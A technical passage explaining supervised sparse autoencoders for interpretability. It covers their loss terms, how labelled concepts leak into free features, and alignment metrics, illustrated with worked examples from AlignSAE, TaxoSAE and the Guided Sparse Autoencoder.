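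Because of the division, the loss can also lower the score of a concept that is present. Suppose subject-actor, verb-see and object-chef all score far above the absent concepts, and subject-actor scores 1 higher than the other two. Its share is then 0.58, which exceeds the target of 1/3, so the gradient is positive and the score falls. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. Equal scores need not harm the reconstruction, because a concept that takes up more of the activation vector can have a longer decoder direction instead of a higher activation.

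Zhang and McCoy's linear probes use separate classifiers for subjects, verbs and objects, so a subject competes only with other subjects. The supervised autoencoder instead puts all 159 concepts in one softmax, so it has to learn from the examples that every sentence contains one concept of each kind.

A concept's frequency affects how its score changes at the start of training. The verb "see" appears in one sentence in five and has a target of 1/3 when it does, so the average target for verb-see over all sentences is 1/15. For subject-actor the average is 1/231. From a uniform start, the average gradient is about −0.060 on the verb's score and about +0.002 on the subject's. The first updates to the encoder biases therefore raise the scores of verbs and slightly lower those of subjects and objects. The encoder learns to tell one subject from another through its rows, since the gradient on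 a row is $(p_j - \tilde{y}_j)\,x$. Each sentence whose subject is an actor moves the subject-actor row towards that sentence's activation vector, and every other sentence moves the row slightly away from its own.

Unlike the reconstruction error, this gradient also reaches features that are not active. The full gradient on a score, with no L1 penalty, is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j} = \begin{cases} -2\,e \cdot d_j + \alpha(p_j - \tilde{y}_j) & \text{if } a_j > 0 \\ \alpha(p_j - \tilde{y}_j) & \text{if } a_j < 0 \end{cases}$$

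where $e$ is the reconstruction residual and $d_j$ the feature's decoder direction. Suppose the subject-actor feature has a negative score on a sentence about an actor. The reconstruction error gives its encoder row no gradient, just as it gives none to an unselected feature in a top-k autoencoder. The labels still raise its score, with a gradient of up to about −0.007 when $\alpha$ is 0.02 and all scores are equal. A feature cannot stay dead unnoticed as long as its concept occurs in the training data, so this design has less need of a loss like AuxK.

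### What the labels leave to reconstruction

The supervision loss does not involve the decoder, so reconstruction alone determines the decoder directions. By then, however, the labels have largely determined which features are active on which sentences.

In the ideal case, each feature would have an activation of 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. Finding the decoder is then an ordinary least-squares problem with 159 yes-or-no variables. Zhang and McCoy's data contain every combination of subject, verb and object once, which gives a simple solution. The bias $b_d$ can be the average activation vector $\bar{x}$, and the direction for subject-actor can be

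$$d_{\text{actor}} = \bar{x}_{\text{actor}} - \bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{actor}}$ is the average over sentences whose subject is an actor. The solution is only approximate on their training set, a random 80% of the sentences. A real supervised autoencoder can also do somewhat better than this, because its activations can vary in strength from one sentence to another. Still, the calculation gives a good idea of what the decoder direction of a supervised feature is likely to contain, namely whatever in the activation vector changes on average when the concept is present. That could include properties that accompany the concept as well as the concept itself.

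Reconstruction also has to help determine whether scores are positive or negative, because adding the same number $c$ to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{a_j + c}}{\sum_i e^{a_i + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{a_j}}{e^c \sum_i e^{a_i}} = p_j$$

ReLU depends on exactly this absolute level. Consider three encoders that all have a gap of 8 between present and absent concepts, and therefore the same supervision loss of 1.12:

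- With scores of 10 and 2, all 159 features are active.
- With scores of 4 and −4, only the three correct features are active.
- With scores of −2 and −10, no feature is active and the reconstruction is the constant $b_d$.

The last encoder would be hard to repair. It ranks the concepts correctly, but the reconstruction error gives it no gradient because every activation is zero, and the supervision loss does not depend on the overall level.

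Zhang and McCoy nevertheless got sparse activations without an L1 penalty. They attribute this to cross-entropy, which "biases features towards negative infinity", but the loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does not by itself push any of them below zero. The sparsity probably also depends on where the scores start. The gradients $p_j - \tilde{y}_j$ add up to zero across the 159 features, because the shares and the targets both add up to 1. Under plain gradient descent, the supervision loss therefore never changes the average score on any input. If that average starts near zero and a gap of 8 develops, the three present concepts score about 7.85 and the 156 absent ones about −0.15. ReLU then removes all the absent ones. Common optimisers rescale the gradient for each weight separately, so they preserve the average only roughly. The reconstruction error also moves the average,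 and can correct one that is too high, since features that are active on the wrong sentences usually make the reconstruction worse.

### Combining supervision with top-k selection

In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) combined labels with top-k selection in their Guided Sparse Autoencoder. They trained it on activation vectors of 4,096 numbers from the language model Llama 3 8B. It has 24,576 features and keeps 2,048 of them per token. Most of the 24,576 are free features, but the first few are reserved for labelled concepts, such as toxicity, Shakespearean style, or one of 24 kinds of private information, including names and telephone numbers.

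The encoder computes scores $h$, and the activations are

$$f = \mathrm{Sigmoid}(\mathrm{TopK}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{Sigmoid}(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h}}$$

The sigmoid turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which Härle and colleagues read as running from absence to full presence of a concept. For $m$ labelled concepts, the supervision loss, which they call the conditioning loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[ y_i \log f_i + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - f_i) \big]$$

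where $y_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. The total loss is this term plus the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the input, with equal weights. Dividing by the length keeps the two terms on a similar scale.

This loss treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no prediction, so the concepts do not compete. A token can have several labels or none, whereas softmax probabilities must sum to 1. For a selected feature, the gradient on its score is $(f_i - y_i)/m$. At a score of zero, the activation is 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5/m for a present concept and +0.5/m for an absent one. Adding a constant to all scores changes the loss, so the loss fixes their absolute level. Within one input, the gradients across concepts need not sum to zero. If a concept is rare, most of its gradient comes from inputs without it, and Härle and colleagues sample examples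 with rarer labels more often during training to compensate.

Labels often apply to a whole text, while the autoencoder reads one token at a time. Each token then gets the label of its text, so even "the" counts as toxic in a toxic passage. These errors are expected to average out, because the same words also occur in harmless passages. That is plausible for words that are equally common in toxic and harmless passages, but a word that merely tends to appear in toxic ones could still come to activate the feature assigned to toxicity.

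An unselected feature gets no gradient from either the conditioning loss or the reconstruction error, because both depend only on the activations after top-k selection. This holds even when the concept is present and the feature should be active. Taken literally, the formula also gives every unselected feature an activation of 0.5, the sigmoid of zero. Härle and colleagues describe the activations as sparse and use 0 for absence, so their code presumably sets unselected features to zero after the sigmoid, but the gradient is zero either way.

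A reserved feature therefore learns only from tokens on which it is among the k largest. If selection were random at the start, it would learn from one token in 12 with their settings, compared with one in 768 at k = 32. They chose k to reduce toxic output, but a large k also makes it much easier for reserved features to start learning.

Their own earlier design avoided the problem. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, also used top-k selection, but applied the label loss to the score before selection. An unselected feature could then still get a gradient from the labels and rise into the top k. Cassano and colleagues do the same with the loss

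$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{c \in T} -\log \mathrm{Sigmoid}(v_c)$$

where $T$ is the set of concepts present and $v_c$ is the score of the feature for concept $c$ before selection. This loss only ever raises scores, because it leaves out the concepts that are absent. A feature with a very high score on every input would minimise it perfectly. The L1 penalty, the reconstruction error and a further penalty on correlations between features for different groups of concepts have to prevent that.

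Supervision can also start from features that are already trained. Cassano and colleagues first train an ordinary top-k autoencoder on activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. For each concept, they then look for the feature that responds to it most selectively. They score each feature by its share of total activation on images with the concept, minus its share on images without it. They assign the concept to the feature with the highest score, and the supervision loss strengthens this existing connection. The labels come from the prompts used to generate the images.

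*AlignSAE* also starts with reconstruction alone, for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and then trains for 500 more with all its losses. Härle and colleagues added their conditioning loss to a public autoencoder already trained on 8.5 billion tokens, and needed only a few million more tokens to train with it. Top-k selection and supervision are thus compatible, and researchers can add the labels after training for reconstruction. They still have to choose whether the labels can change a feature that top-k has not selected.

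### Labels that decide which features are active

A supervision loss is unnecessary if the labels themselves determine which features are active. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder this way in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, with a decoder but no encoder.

They give each concept a block of $d$ entries in the hidden layer. If the concept is absent from an input, its block is zero. If the concept is present, the block contains $d$ numbers that training can adjust, and these numbers are the same for every input with that concept. For $n$ inputs and $K$ concepts, the blocks form a matrix $Y$ with $dK$ rows and $n$ columns. Training adjusts the non-zero entries of $Y$ and the decoder $W_2$ together to minimise

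$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert X - W_2\, \sigma(Y) \rVert_2$$

where the columns of $X$ are the vectors to reconstruct and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. There is no L1 penalty and no top-k selection, because the number of active blocks always equals the number of labelled concepts. On "the actor will see the chef", three blocks out of 159 would be non-zero before training and remain the only ones throughout.

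Since a block has the same values wherever it appears, each concept $k$ adds one fixed vector $v_k$ to the output, and the reconstruction of an input with the set of concepts $S$ is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k \in S} v_k$$

This is the least-squares problem from the ideal version of Zhang and McCoy's autoencoder, without the separate bias. A larger $d$ cannot improve the best possible reconstruction, because the sum of ten decoder columns, each multiplied by a fixed number, is still a single vector. El Harzli and colleagues suggest increasing $d$ to separate concepts more finely, but with this linear decoder, doing so could at most change how training proceeds.

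The sum has a single best solution only if the concepts occur in enough different combinations. If every prompt with a gun also mentioned a hat, training could move any part of the gun's vector into the hat's without changing the error. Removing the gun might then also remove part of the hat.

They tested the design on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using prompt embeddings, which are vectors of about 1.3 million numbers that each represent a prompt for the image generator. They trained it on about 1,500 prompts describing a person's hair and eye colour, pose, surroundings and held objects. With $d$ = 10, training took about 12 minutes on one GPU. To change brown hair to blond, they set the block for brown hair to zero, filled in the learned values for blond hair, and passed the decoder's output to the image generator. The edits produced combinations missing from the training prompts, such as a person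 with blond hair and blue eyes on horseback.

El Harzli and colleagues inspected more than 50 images by eye, and the hair colour had changed correctly in every one. Even with no failures in 50 independent attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. They show their other edits, such as replacing a gun with a cup of coffee, only as individual examples.

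Without an encoder, the method can write a concept into a vector but cannot detect one. El Harzli and colleagues describe a version with an encoder $f_\theta$, which they did not train:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert X - W_2\,[f_\theta(X) \odot M] \rVert_2$$

Here $M$ is a label mask with ones in the blocks of the concepts that are present and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The strength of each concept could now vary between inputs, so a larger $d$ could improve the reconstruction. But the mask removes the encoder's output for absent concepts before the loss is computed, so the loss does not train the encoder to keep that output near zero. A new input without labels has no mask, so the encoder could activate any block. A supervision loss that lowers the scores of absent concepts trains the encoder to use the activation vector alone to distinguish present concepts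 from absent ones.

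## Keeping labelled concepts out of the unlabelled features

Zhang and McCoy could assign all 159 of their features in advance because their sentences differ only in subject, verb and object. Ordinary text varies in far more ways than anyone has labelled. Most supervised autoencoders therefore combine reserved features, one for each labelled concept, with free features, which have no assigned concept and are trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. However, the free features can come to represent the labelled concepts as well.

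### Assigning a concept and isolating it

Suppose six reserved features represent what a question asks about a person, such as a birth date or an employer. The activation vector for "When was Megan Kian Valencia born?" also depends on the name, which has no label. Without unlabelled features, the autoencoder could reproduce the differences between people only by varying the six activations, which would then mix the labelled concept with the name. This is called concept leakage in research on concept bottleneck models, which predict only from a layer of labelled concepts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), Sawada and Nakamura attributed leakage to layers too small to hold all the information in an image, and added unlabelled concepts to make room.

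Once there are free features, information about a labelled concept can leak into them. Suppose that a concept adds a vector $v$ to the activation vector. The reserved feature can contribute all of $v$, or it can contribute a tenth and leave the rest to a free feature. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, and the supervision loss is the same because it does not involve the decoder. The labels therefore assign the concept to a feature without ensuring that it is isolated there.

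A reserved feature that responds perfectly to its concept is a good detector even if a free feature carries a copy of the concept. But setting the reserved feature to zero may then leave most of the concept in the reconstruction, and adding its decoder direction to the network's activations may have little effect.

Härle and colleagues measure isolation by removing the feature that best predicts a concept and testing how well the remaining features predict it. In their example, from a public autoencoder trained without labels on Llama 3 8B, the best single feature predicted the concept with 75% accuracy. After its removal, the next best still reached 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

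### Reserved and free features in AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Minglai Yang and colleagues add a loss meant to keep labelled concepts out of the free features. They work with GPT-2, a small language model with activation vectors of 768 numbers, which they first fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The concepts are six relations between a person and a fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each concept has one reserved feature, and another 10,000 features are free. The autoencoder reads the activation vector at the last token of a question, just before GPT-2 starts to answer. It uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of top-k selection.

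A harder task has 20 relations among 60 people and uses 100,000 free features. It includes two-step questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" GPT-2 has to output the intermediate person's name and then the final person's, and training ties each step to the feature for its relation.

After a first stage that trains the autoencoder mainly for reconstruction, the second stage uses the loss

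$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bind}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{decor}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}$$

The reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ trains the free features to represent whatever the labels leave out, such as the person's name. As in Zhang and McCoy's autoencoder, it is the only term that trains the decoder. The sparsity term is an L1 penalty, which the detailed formula averages over the free features only. This favours using reserved features instead, but very weakly. With 10,000 free features and a weight of 0.001, a free feature with an activation of 1 adds one ten-millionth to the loss.

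AlignSAE's supervision loss, called the binding loss, ties each relation to its reserved feature. It is a softmax cross-entropy like Zhang and McCoy's, but its formula uses activations after ReLU instead of scores before it. A reserved feature with a negative score therefore gets no gradient from the labels, even on a question about its own relation. The wrong features' activations also cannot fall below zero, so the correct feature has to be strongly active to make the loss small. If the other five are at zero, it needs an activation of about 4.1 to reach the binding loss of 0.076 that Yang and colleagues report.

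### The decorrelation loss

To stop free features from copying the reserved ones, the decorrelation loss penalises every pair of a reserved and a free feature whose activations rise and fall together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decor}} = \sum_{r} \sum_{j} \left( \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} (z_{b,r} - \bar{z}_r)(z_{b,j} - \bar{z}_j) \right)^2$$

Here $r$ runs over the reserved features, $j$ over the free features and $b$ over the $B$ questions in a batch, and $\bar{z}$ is a feature's average activation in that batch. The expression in the large brackets is the covariance of the two features.

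In a batch of four questions, the birth-city feature might have activations 1, 1, 0 and 0. A free feature with the same activations has a covariance of 0.25 with it and adds 0.0625 to the loss. A free feature with activations 1, 0, 1 and 0 has zero covariance with it and adds nothing. This feature might respond to a name that occurs in both birth-city questions and employer questions. The loss therefore still lets free features represent people.

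The main text of the paper describes this term as a correlation, but the detailed formula gives a covariance, which depends on how large the activations are. The loss can therefore be small even when the free features carry a labelled concept. If a hundred free features each copy the birth-city feature at a hundredth of its strength, together they can write as much of the concept into the reconstruction as one full copy, but they add only 0.000625 to the loss, a hundredth as much. If the loss used correlations, each weak copy would add as much as a full one. Both versions also measure free features one at a time, so they can fail to detect a concept that depends on a combination. For example, if a relation is present exactly when only one of two free features is active, each feature can be uncorrelated with the relation even though the two together identify it.

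Cassano and colleagues use a decorrelation penalty, but it acts only between groups of labelled concepts, such as objects and styles, and does not cover the free features. To erase a concept from an image generator, they change only the one feature assigned to it, so they depend on the label loss and the L1 penalty to concentrate the concept in that feature.

### The value loss

AlignSAE's remaining term, the value loss, is meant to make a reserved feature encode information about the answer as well as the type of question. For each question, a small network specific to the relation predicts the first token of the answer from a single number, the activation of the correct reserved feature. For a question about where someone studied, the university feature's activation would thus have to vary with the university. These networks are used only in training, not in the later tests on GPT-2.

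A single number can carry only limited information about hundreds of possible universities and employers. The value loss was still 3.41 at the end of training, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 30 tokens. A loss this large does not support Yang and colleagues' claim that the term guarantees that each feature predicts the actual answer. With the published weights, the value loss makes up more than 90% of the total loss.

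### Removing one loss at a time

Yang and colleagues repeated the second stage of training without each term in turn to find out what it contributes. They measured alignment as the share of questions on which the correct reserved feature is the strongest of the six, averaged over the relations. The unseen templates use different wording, for example "What is X's alma mater?" instead of "Where did X go to college?". In a swap test, they also added the decoder direction of another relation to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the answer changed to match that relation.

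| Second-stage training | Alignment, training templates | Alignment, unseen templates | Swap success | Best swap strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All losses | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No binding | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| No value loss | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

Without the binding loss, alignment is at the chance level of one in six. This is expected, because no other term consistently pushes a particular relation towards a particular feature.

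The version without decorrelation most clearly shows that a concept can be assigned to a feature without being isolated in it. The correct feature is still the strongest on more than two thirds of questions with unseen wording, but adding its direction almost never changes the answer as intended. The decoder gradient suggests why. A feature's decoder direction learns only from the residual, and by the end of the first stage the free features already reconstruct most of the vector, including the relation. This leaves little of the relation for a reserved direction to learn. The decorrelation loss discourages the free features from varying with the relation, so that part of the vector reappears in the residual, where the reserved direction can learn it. This account does not explain why alignment on the training templates also fell, from 1.000 to 0.711, since the binding loss still trained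 the encoder on those questions.

Without the value loss, alignment is near chance even on the training templates, where the binding loss directly rewards the correct answer. Yet swaps succeed 72% of the time. This could happen if a single reserved feature was the strongest on almost every question. Alignment would then be about one in six even if the other five features still followed their own relations at a lower level. The strength of 100 is hard to compare with the full version's 2, because each strength multiplies a decoder direction whose length can differ between versions.

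### The unsupervised first stage

Yang and colleagues introduced the first stage because they expected binding to be unstable without it. To test this, they trained a version with all the losses from the start. Its reconstruction loss was 0.0412, compared with 0.0256 for the two-stage version, and its sparsity loss was about 13 times higher. Its free features also overlapped much more, with a covariance score of 158 instead of 4.8. But binding worked about equally well, with alignment on held-out questions of 0.970 without the first stage and 0.954 with it. The version without a first stage presumably also had 100 fewer epochs of training, which may account for part of the difference in reconstruction.

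A further small test used 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts about films, places, people and other subjects. Each relation had up to 90 entities, and the autoencoder had 91 reserved features. Alignment averaged 95.6%. On unseen templates and people, the correct feature was the strongest for 75.7% of questions, compared with about 1.1% by chance. The two relations with noticeably worse results had only four and six entities to learn from. The binding loss can therefore handle many more than six concepts, though its accuracy drops considerably on wording and people outside the training data. These figures measure assignment and do not show whether the free features also carry the 91 relations.

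### Pruning instead of a penalty

Another way to leave room for reserved features is to delete some of the free ones. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for image models. They started from an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained without labels on the image encoder CLIP, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They scored every feature on how closely it matched a named concept and on how well it steered a second model towards that concept. In one steering test, they activated the feature while the model described a blank white image in one word.
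2. They kept the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores, deleted the rest and froze the ones they had kept.
3. They compared a list of wanted concepts with the remaining features and added a reserved feature only for each concept that was missing.
4. They trained the new features to improve the reconstruction and to match concept scores from another CLIP model, so nobody had to label the images by hand. A further loss trained the decoder so that the concepts could be read back from the reconstruction.

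Deleting features leaves a larger residual for the new decoder directions to learn from, much as decorrelation does in AlignSAE. The method also doesn't reserve a feature for a concept that a free feature already represents well. But the matching tool assigns each free feature only its best-fitting concept. A concept can therefore count as missing even though several remaining features respond to it weakly, and no loss removes those responses.

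With the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, the average score for matching a concept rose from 0.154 for the original autoencoder to 0.244 for the new one. Most of this gain came from deleting weak features, since the 30,000 that remained already averaged 0.238. The new reserved features scored 0.323 on this measure, clearly the highest of any group. In one of the steering tests they scored 0.231, above the deleted features (0.144) but below the features that Kulkarni and colleagues had kept (0.263).

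### General and specific concepts

Labelled concepts can also overlap with each other. Every question about a cow is also about a mammal and a vertebrate, but a flat list of reserved features treats the three as separate. *TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) addresses this with a stack of three autoencoders, one for each level of generality. The first encodes GPT-2's activation vector and has reserved features for 18 animals. The second encodes the first one's reconstruction and has features for six classes, such as mammal and bird. The third encodes the second one's reconstruction and distinguishes vertebrates from invertebrates. A second dataset has the same structure for facts about people, with 18 specific relations such as father and employer, six broader ones such as immediate family and employment, and three at the most general level.

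The training questions have labels only for the specific concept. To get a label for the next level, the program adds up the probabilities that the lower autoencoder gives to the members of each group and chooses the group with the largest total:

$$\tilde{u}^{(k+1)} = \arg\max_{g} \sum_{i \in g} p_i^{(k)}$$

Here $p_i^{(k)}$ is the softmax probability of concept $i$ at level $k$, and the sum runs over the concepts that belong to group $g$. Suppose the first autoencoder gives 0.40 to eagle, 0.30 to cow, 0.25 to antelope and 0.05 to bat. Eagle is the most likely animal, but the three mammals add up to 0.60, so the label for the second autoencoder is mammal. A binding loss then trains the mammal feature to be the strongest at that level. Once the first autoencoder identifies the animals correctly, the labels are the same as those from looking up each animal's class.

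Each autoencoder in the stack also has 10,000 free features and 20 that Guo and colleagues call complement features. The complement features represent the other part of the question. In "How many years does a cow typically live?", cow is the hierarchy concept and typical lifespan is the complement. In the dataset about people, the complement is the person, which AlignSAE left to the free features. One decorrelation loss separates the hierarchy features from the complement features, and another separates the hierarchy features from the free features.

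The value loss also differs from AlignSAE's, which uses only one feature at a time. It predicts the answer from the hierarchy and complement features together, so the strength of the cow feature does not have to encode a lifespan. The general levels can have several correct answers, because the answers for mammal include those for cow, antelope and bat. Replacing this loss with AlignSAE's lowered swap success at the middle level from 41.8% to 38.3% for people and from 27.6% to 22.1% for animals.

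The dataset about people provides a second test of the individual losses. Here, readout is the share of questions about specific relations for which the correct feature is clearly the strongest.

| Loss removed | Readout, specific level | Swap success, specific level | Swap success, middle level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0% | 84.7% | 41.8% |
| Hierarchy binding | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
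| Complement binding | 100.0% | 60.1% | 42.0% |
| Value loss | 100.0% | 82.0% | 15.2% |
| Decorrelation from complement features | 100.0% | 80.6% | 37.0% |
| Decorrelation from free features | 100.0% | 88.6% | 24.2% |

Binding is again essential, but two of AlignSAE's other results do not hold here. Removing the value loss leaves readout perfect, so it is less likely that reserved features generally need this term to align. Removing the decorrelation from free features does not make specific swaps fail either. Their success rate rises slightly, from 84.7% to 88.6%, although this may be chance, since Guo and colleagues treat even a 7.6-point change in this measure as within the variation between training runs. At the middle level, the rate falls from 41.8% to 24.2%, which is much larger than the variation there (a standard deviation of 1.5 points). Decorrelation therefore helps with some interventions,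 but a concept can be controllable without it.

Reserved features can also duplicate one another. To test whether the stack was necessary, Guo and colleagues put all 27 relations into a single AlignSAE-style autoencoder with labels at every level. It identified the specific relations perfectly, but swaps between them succeeded only 5.5% of the time. Changing the feature for a specific relation left the features for its broader groups unchanged, so the reconstruction still contained evidence for the original relation. AlignSAE's decorrelation loss does not prevent this, because it compares reserved features only with free ones. In the stack, the autoencoder used to swap specific relations has no features for the broader groups, and the higher autoencoders take the edited reconstruction as input.

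Guo and colleagues also tested isolation by suppressing one reserved feature at a time. GPT-2's accuracy on questions about that feature's concept fell to between 0% and 2%, while its accuracy on other concepts stayed between 91% and 100%. The procedure multiplies the feature's activation by $1 - \beta$, and they tried strengths $\beta$ from 1, which sets the activation to zero, to 160, which makes it strongly negative. This weakens the evidence for isolation, because a strongly negative activation could also cancel a copy of the concept in the free features. On the dataset about people, suppression worked just as well without the loss that decorrelates hierarchy features from free ones.

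## How alignment between features and concepts is measured

A feature can be aligned with a concept in three senses. It may predict the concept, meaning it is more active when the concept is present. It may isolate the concept, meaning no other feature carries the same information. It may also be selective, meaning it responds only to that concept.

A feature can have one of these properties and lack another. In the template sentences of Zhang and McCoy, suppose that features A and B are both active exactly when the subject is an actor. Each predicts subject-actor perfectly and responds to nothing else, but neither isolates it, because B still identifies the actors with A set to zero. Suppose instead that only feature C responds to actors as subjects, but that it also responds to chefs as objects. C isolates the concept but is not selective, since about half of the sentences that activate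 it have some other subject.

### Feature quality

Feature quality measures prediction. It is the probability that a feature is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on a random sentence without it:

$$Q = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in N} \left[ \mathbb{1}\{z_i > z_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\{z_i = z_j\} \right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of sentences with the concept, $N$ is the set of sentences without it, and $z_i$ is the feature's activation on sentence $i$. A tie counts as half, so a feature that is never active scores 50%, the same as chance.

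Suppose a feature has activations of 2.0, 1.2 and 0 on three sentences with its concept, and 1.5, 0.4, 0 and 0 on four sentences without it. Pairing each sentence in the first group with each in the second gives 12 pairs. The 2.0 is higher than all four activations in the second group, which gives 4 points. The 1.2 is higher than three of them, which gives 3. The 0 is lower than two and equal to two, and each tie counts as half a point, which gives 1. Feature quality is therefore 8/12, or 67%. This measure is the same as the area under the ROC curve.

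When a concept is rare, a feature's score drops little if the feature is also active on sentences without the concept. If feature C is always either 0 or 1, it is active on all 385 sentences with an actor as subject and on 380 of the 29,260 others. Its quality for subject-actor is 99.4%, because the 380 errors are a small part of the comparison group. A narrower feature, active only on sentences beginning "the actor will see", is never active for the wrong subject but scores only 60%, because it misses four fifths of the actor sentences.

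### Diagonal accuracy and fragmentation

The alignment figures for *AlignSAE* in the previous section are diagonal accuracies. Diagonal accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct reserved feature is the strongest reserved feature, averaged over the relations. It excludes the free features, so it does not test isolation, and a feature counts as correct even if it is only slightly stronger than the other reserved features. It also depends on which layer the autoencoder's input activations come from. On test questions, it was 0.238 in GPT-2's earliest layer and 1.000 in the middle layer used for the main results. All the questions end with a question mark, so the early activation vector at that token presumably contains little information about the preceding words.

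Two further scores describe how a concept's activation is spread over features. Let $B_{c,k}$ be feature $k$'s average activation on inputs with concept $c$, divided by the total for all the features considered. Then

$$\text{effective number of features} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k} \ln B_{c,k}\Big), \qquad \text{top-1 concentration} = \max_k B_{c,k}$$

If three features have average activations of 8, 1 and 1, their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The effective number of features is about 1.9 and the top-1 concentration is 0.8. If a single feature had all the activation, both scores would be 1.

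*AlignSAE* reports an effective number of features close to 1 for its own autoencoder and hundreds to thousands for one trained without labels, but the two numbers cover different sets of features. In the definition, $k$ runs only over the reserved features. With six relations, the supervised autoencoder's value therefore cannot exceed 6, however much its 10,000 free features contribute. The unsupervised autoencoder's value can reach the hundreds only if the calculation includes all its features.

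The published losses give a rough estimate of a like-for-like count. The sparsity loss, which is the average activation of a free feature, ended at 0.0209, so the free features' activations add up to about 209 per question. A reserved feature with an activation of 4.1, the level implied by the reported binding loss, would make up only about 2% of the total.

Counting every feature would be fair to both autoencoders, but it would not measure how fragmented a concept is. A feature that responds to a person's name or is active on every question counts as much as a partial copy of the relation. The large numbers for the unsupervised autoencoder therefore show that many features are active on these questions, but they do not show that the relation is spread over hundreds of features.

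The Mutual Information Gap avoids this problem by counting only what a feature reveals about the concept. Mutual information, $I(z_j; c)$, is the amount by which knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. The gap compares the two most informative features, $j_1$ and $j_2$:

$$\text{MIG}_c = \frac{I(z_{j_1}; c) - I(z_{j_2}; c)}{H(c)}$$

where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty before looking at any feature. Exact copies such as A and B give a gap of zero.

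With six relations, the average gap was 0.173 for AlignSAE and 0.000 for the autoencoder without labels. With 20 relations, the gaps were 0.035 and 0.004. The calculation again uses the reserved features, and the paper does not specify which features were used instead for the unsupervised autoencoder. The gap of 0.173 is surprisingly low, because six equally common relations, each with a feature that is active exactly when its relation is present, would give a gap of about 0.93. Either the reserved features respond to one another's relations more than a diagonal accuracy of 1.000 suggests, or the calculation divided by the uncertainty about all six relations at once, which would lower the maximum to about 0.23.

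### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A monosemantic feature represents one concept and no other. Härle and colleagues designed the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) to combine prediction and isolation in one number. They compute it for each concept with decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features:

1. They train a tree to predict the concept from all the feature activations. The question at its root uses the most informative feature, and the accuracy of that question alone is $A_0$.
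2. They record the accuracy $C_i$ as the tree uses more features, up to the number $n$ at which it is almost perfect.
3. They remove the root feature and train a new tree. The accuracy of the new root is $A_1$.

The local score measures how much accuracy falls when the best feature is gone, and the global score measures how little the other features add to it:

$$\text{local} = 2(A_0 - A_1), \qquad \text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (C_i - A_0)$$

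$$\text{FMS} = A_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}$$

For several concepts, the final score is the average. A variant called FMS@5 removes the best five features instead of one.

Härle and colleagues use the public Llama 3 8B autoencoder from the previous section as their example. Its best feature reached 75% accuracy and its next best reached 70%, so the local score is 2 × (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.10. The global score was 0.79 because using more features raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. The combined score is therefore 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79)/2 ≈ 0.334. They report 0.34, presumably from unrounded values.

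A perfect, fully isolated feature scores 1. If it has an exact copy, as feature A does, the local score drops to 0 and the FMS to 0.5. If no feature contains any information about the concept, accuracy stays at 50% throughout, so the local score is 0, the global score is 1 and the FMS is 0.25. Scores near 0.25 are therefore harder to interpret, because they can come from useless features or from a concept spread across many features.

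Härle and colleagues compared their Guided Sparse Autoencoder with a version that had the same top-k selection but no conditioning loss, so the difference between the two comes from the labels. The privacy scores are averages over 24 kinds of personal information.

| Concept | Training | Best feature's accuracy | Local | Global | FMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Unsupervised | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
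| Toxicity | Guided | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Unsupervised | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | Guided | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Privacy | Unsupervised | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Privacy | Guided | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Average | Unsupervised | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Average | Guided | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

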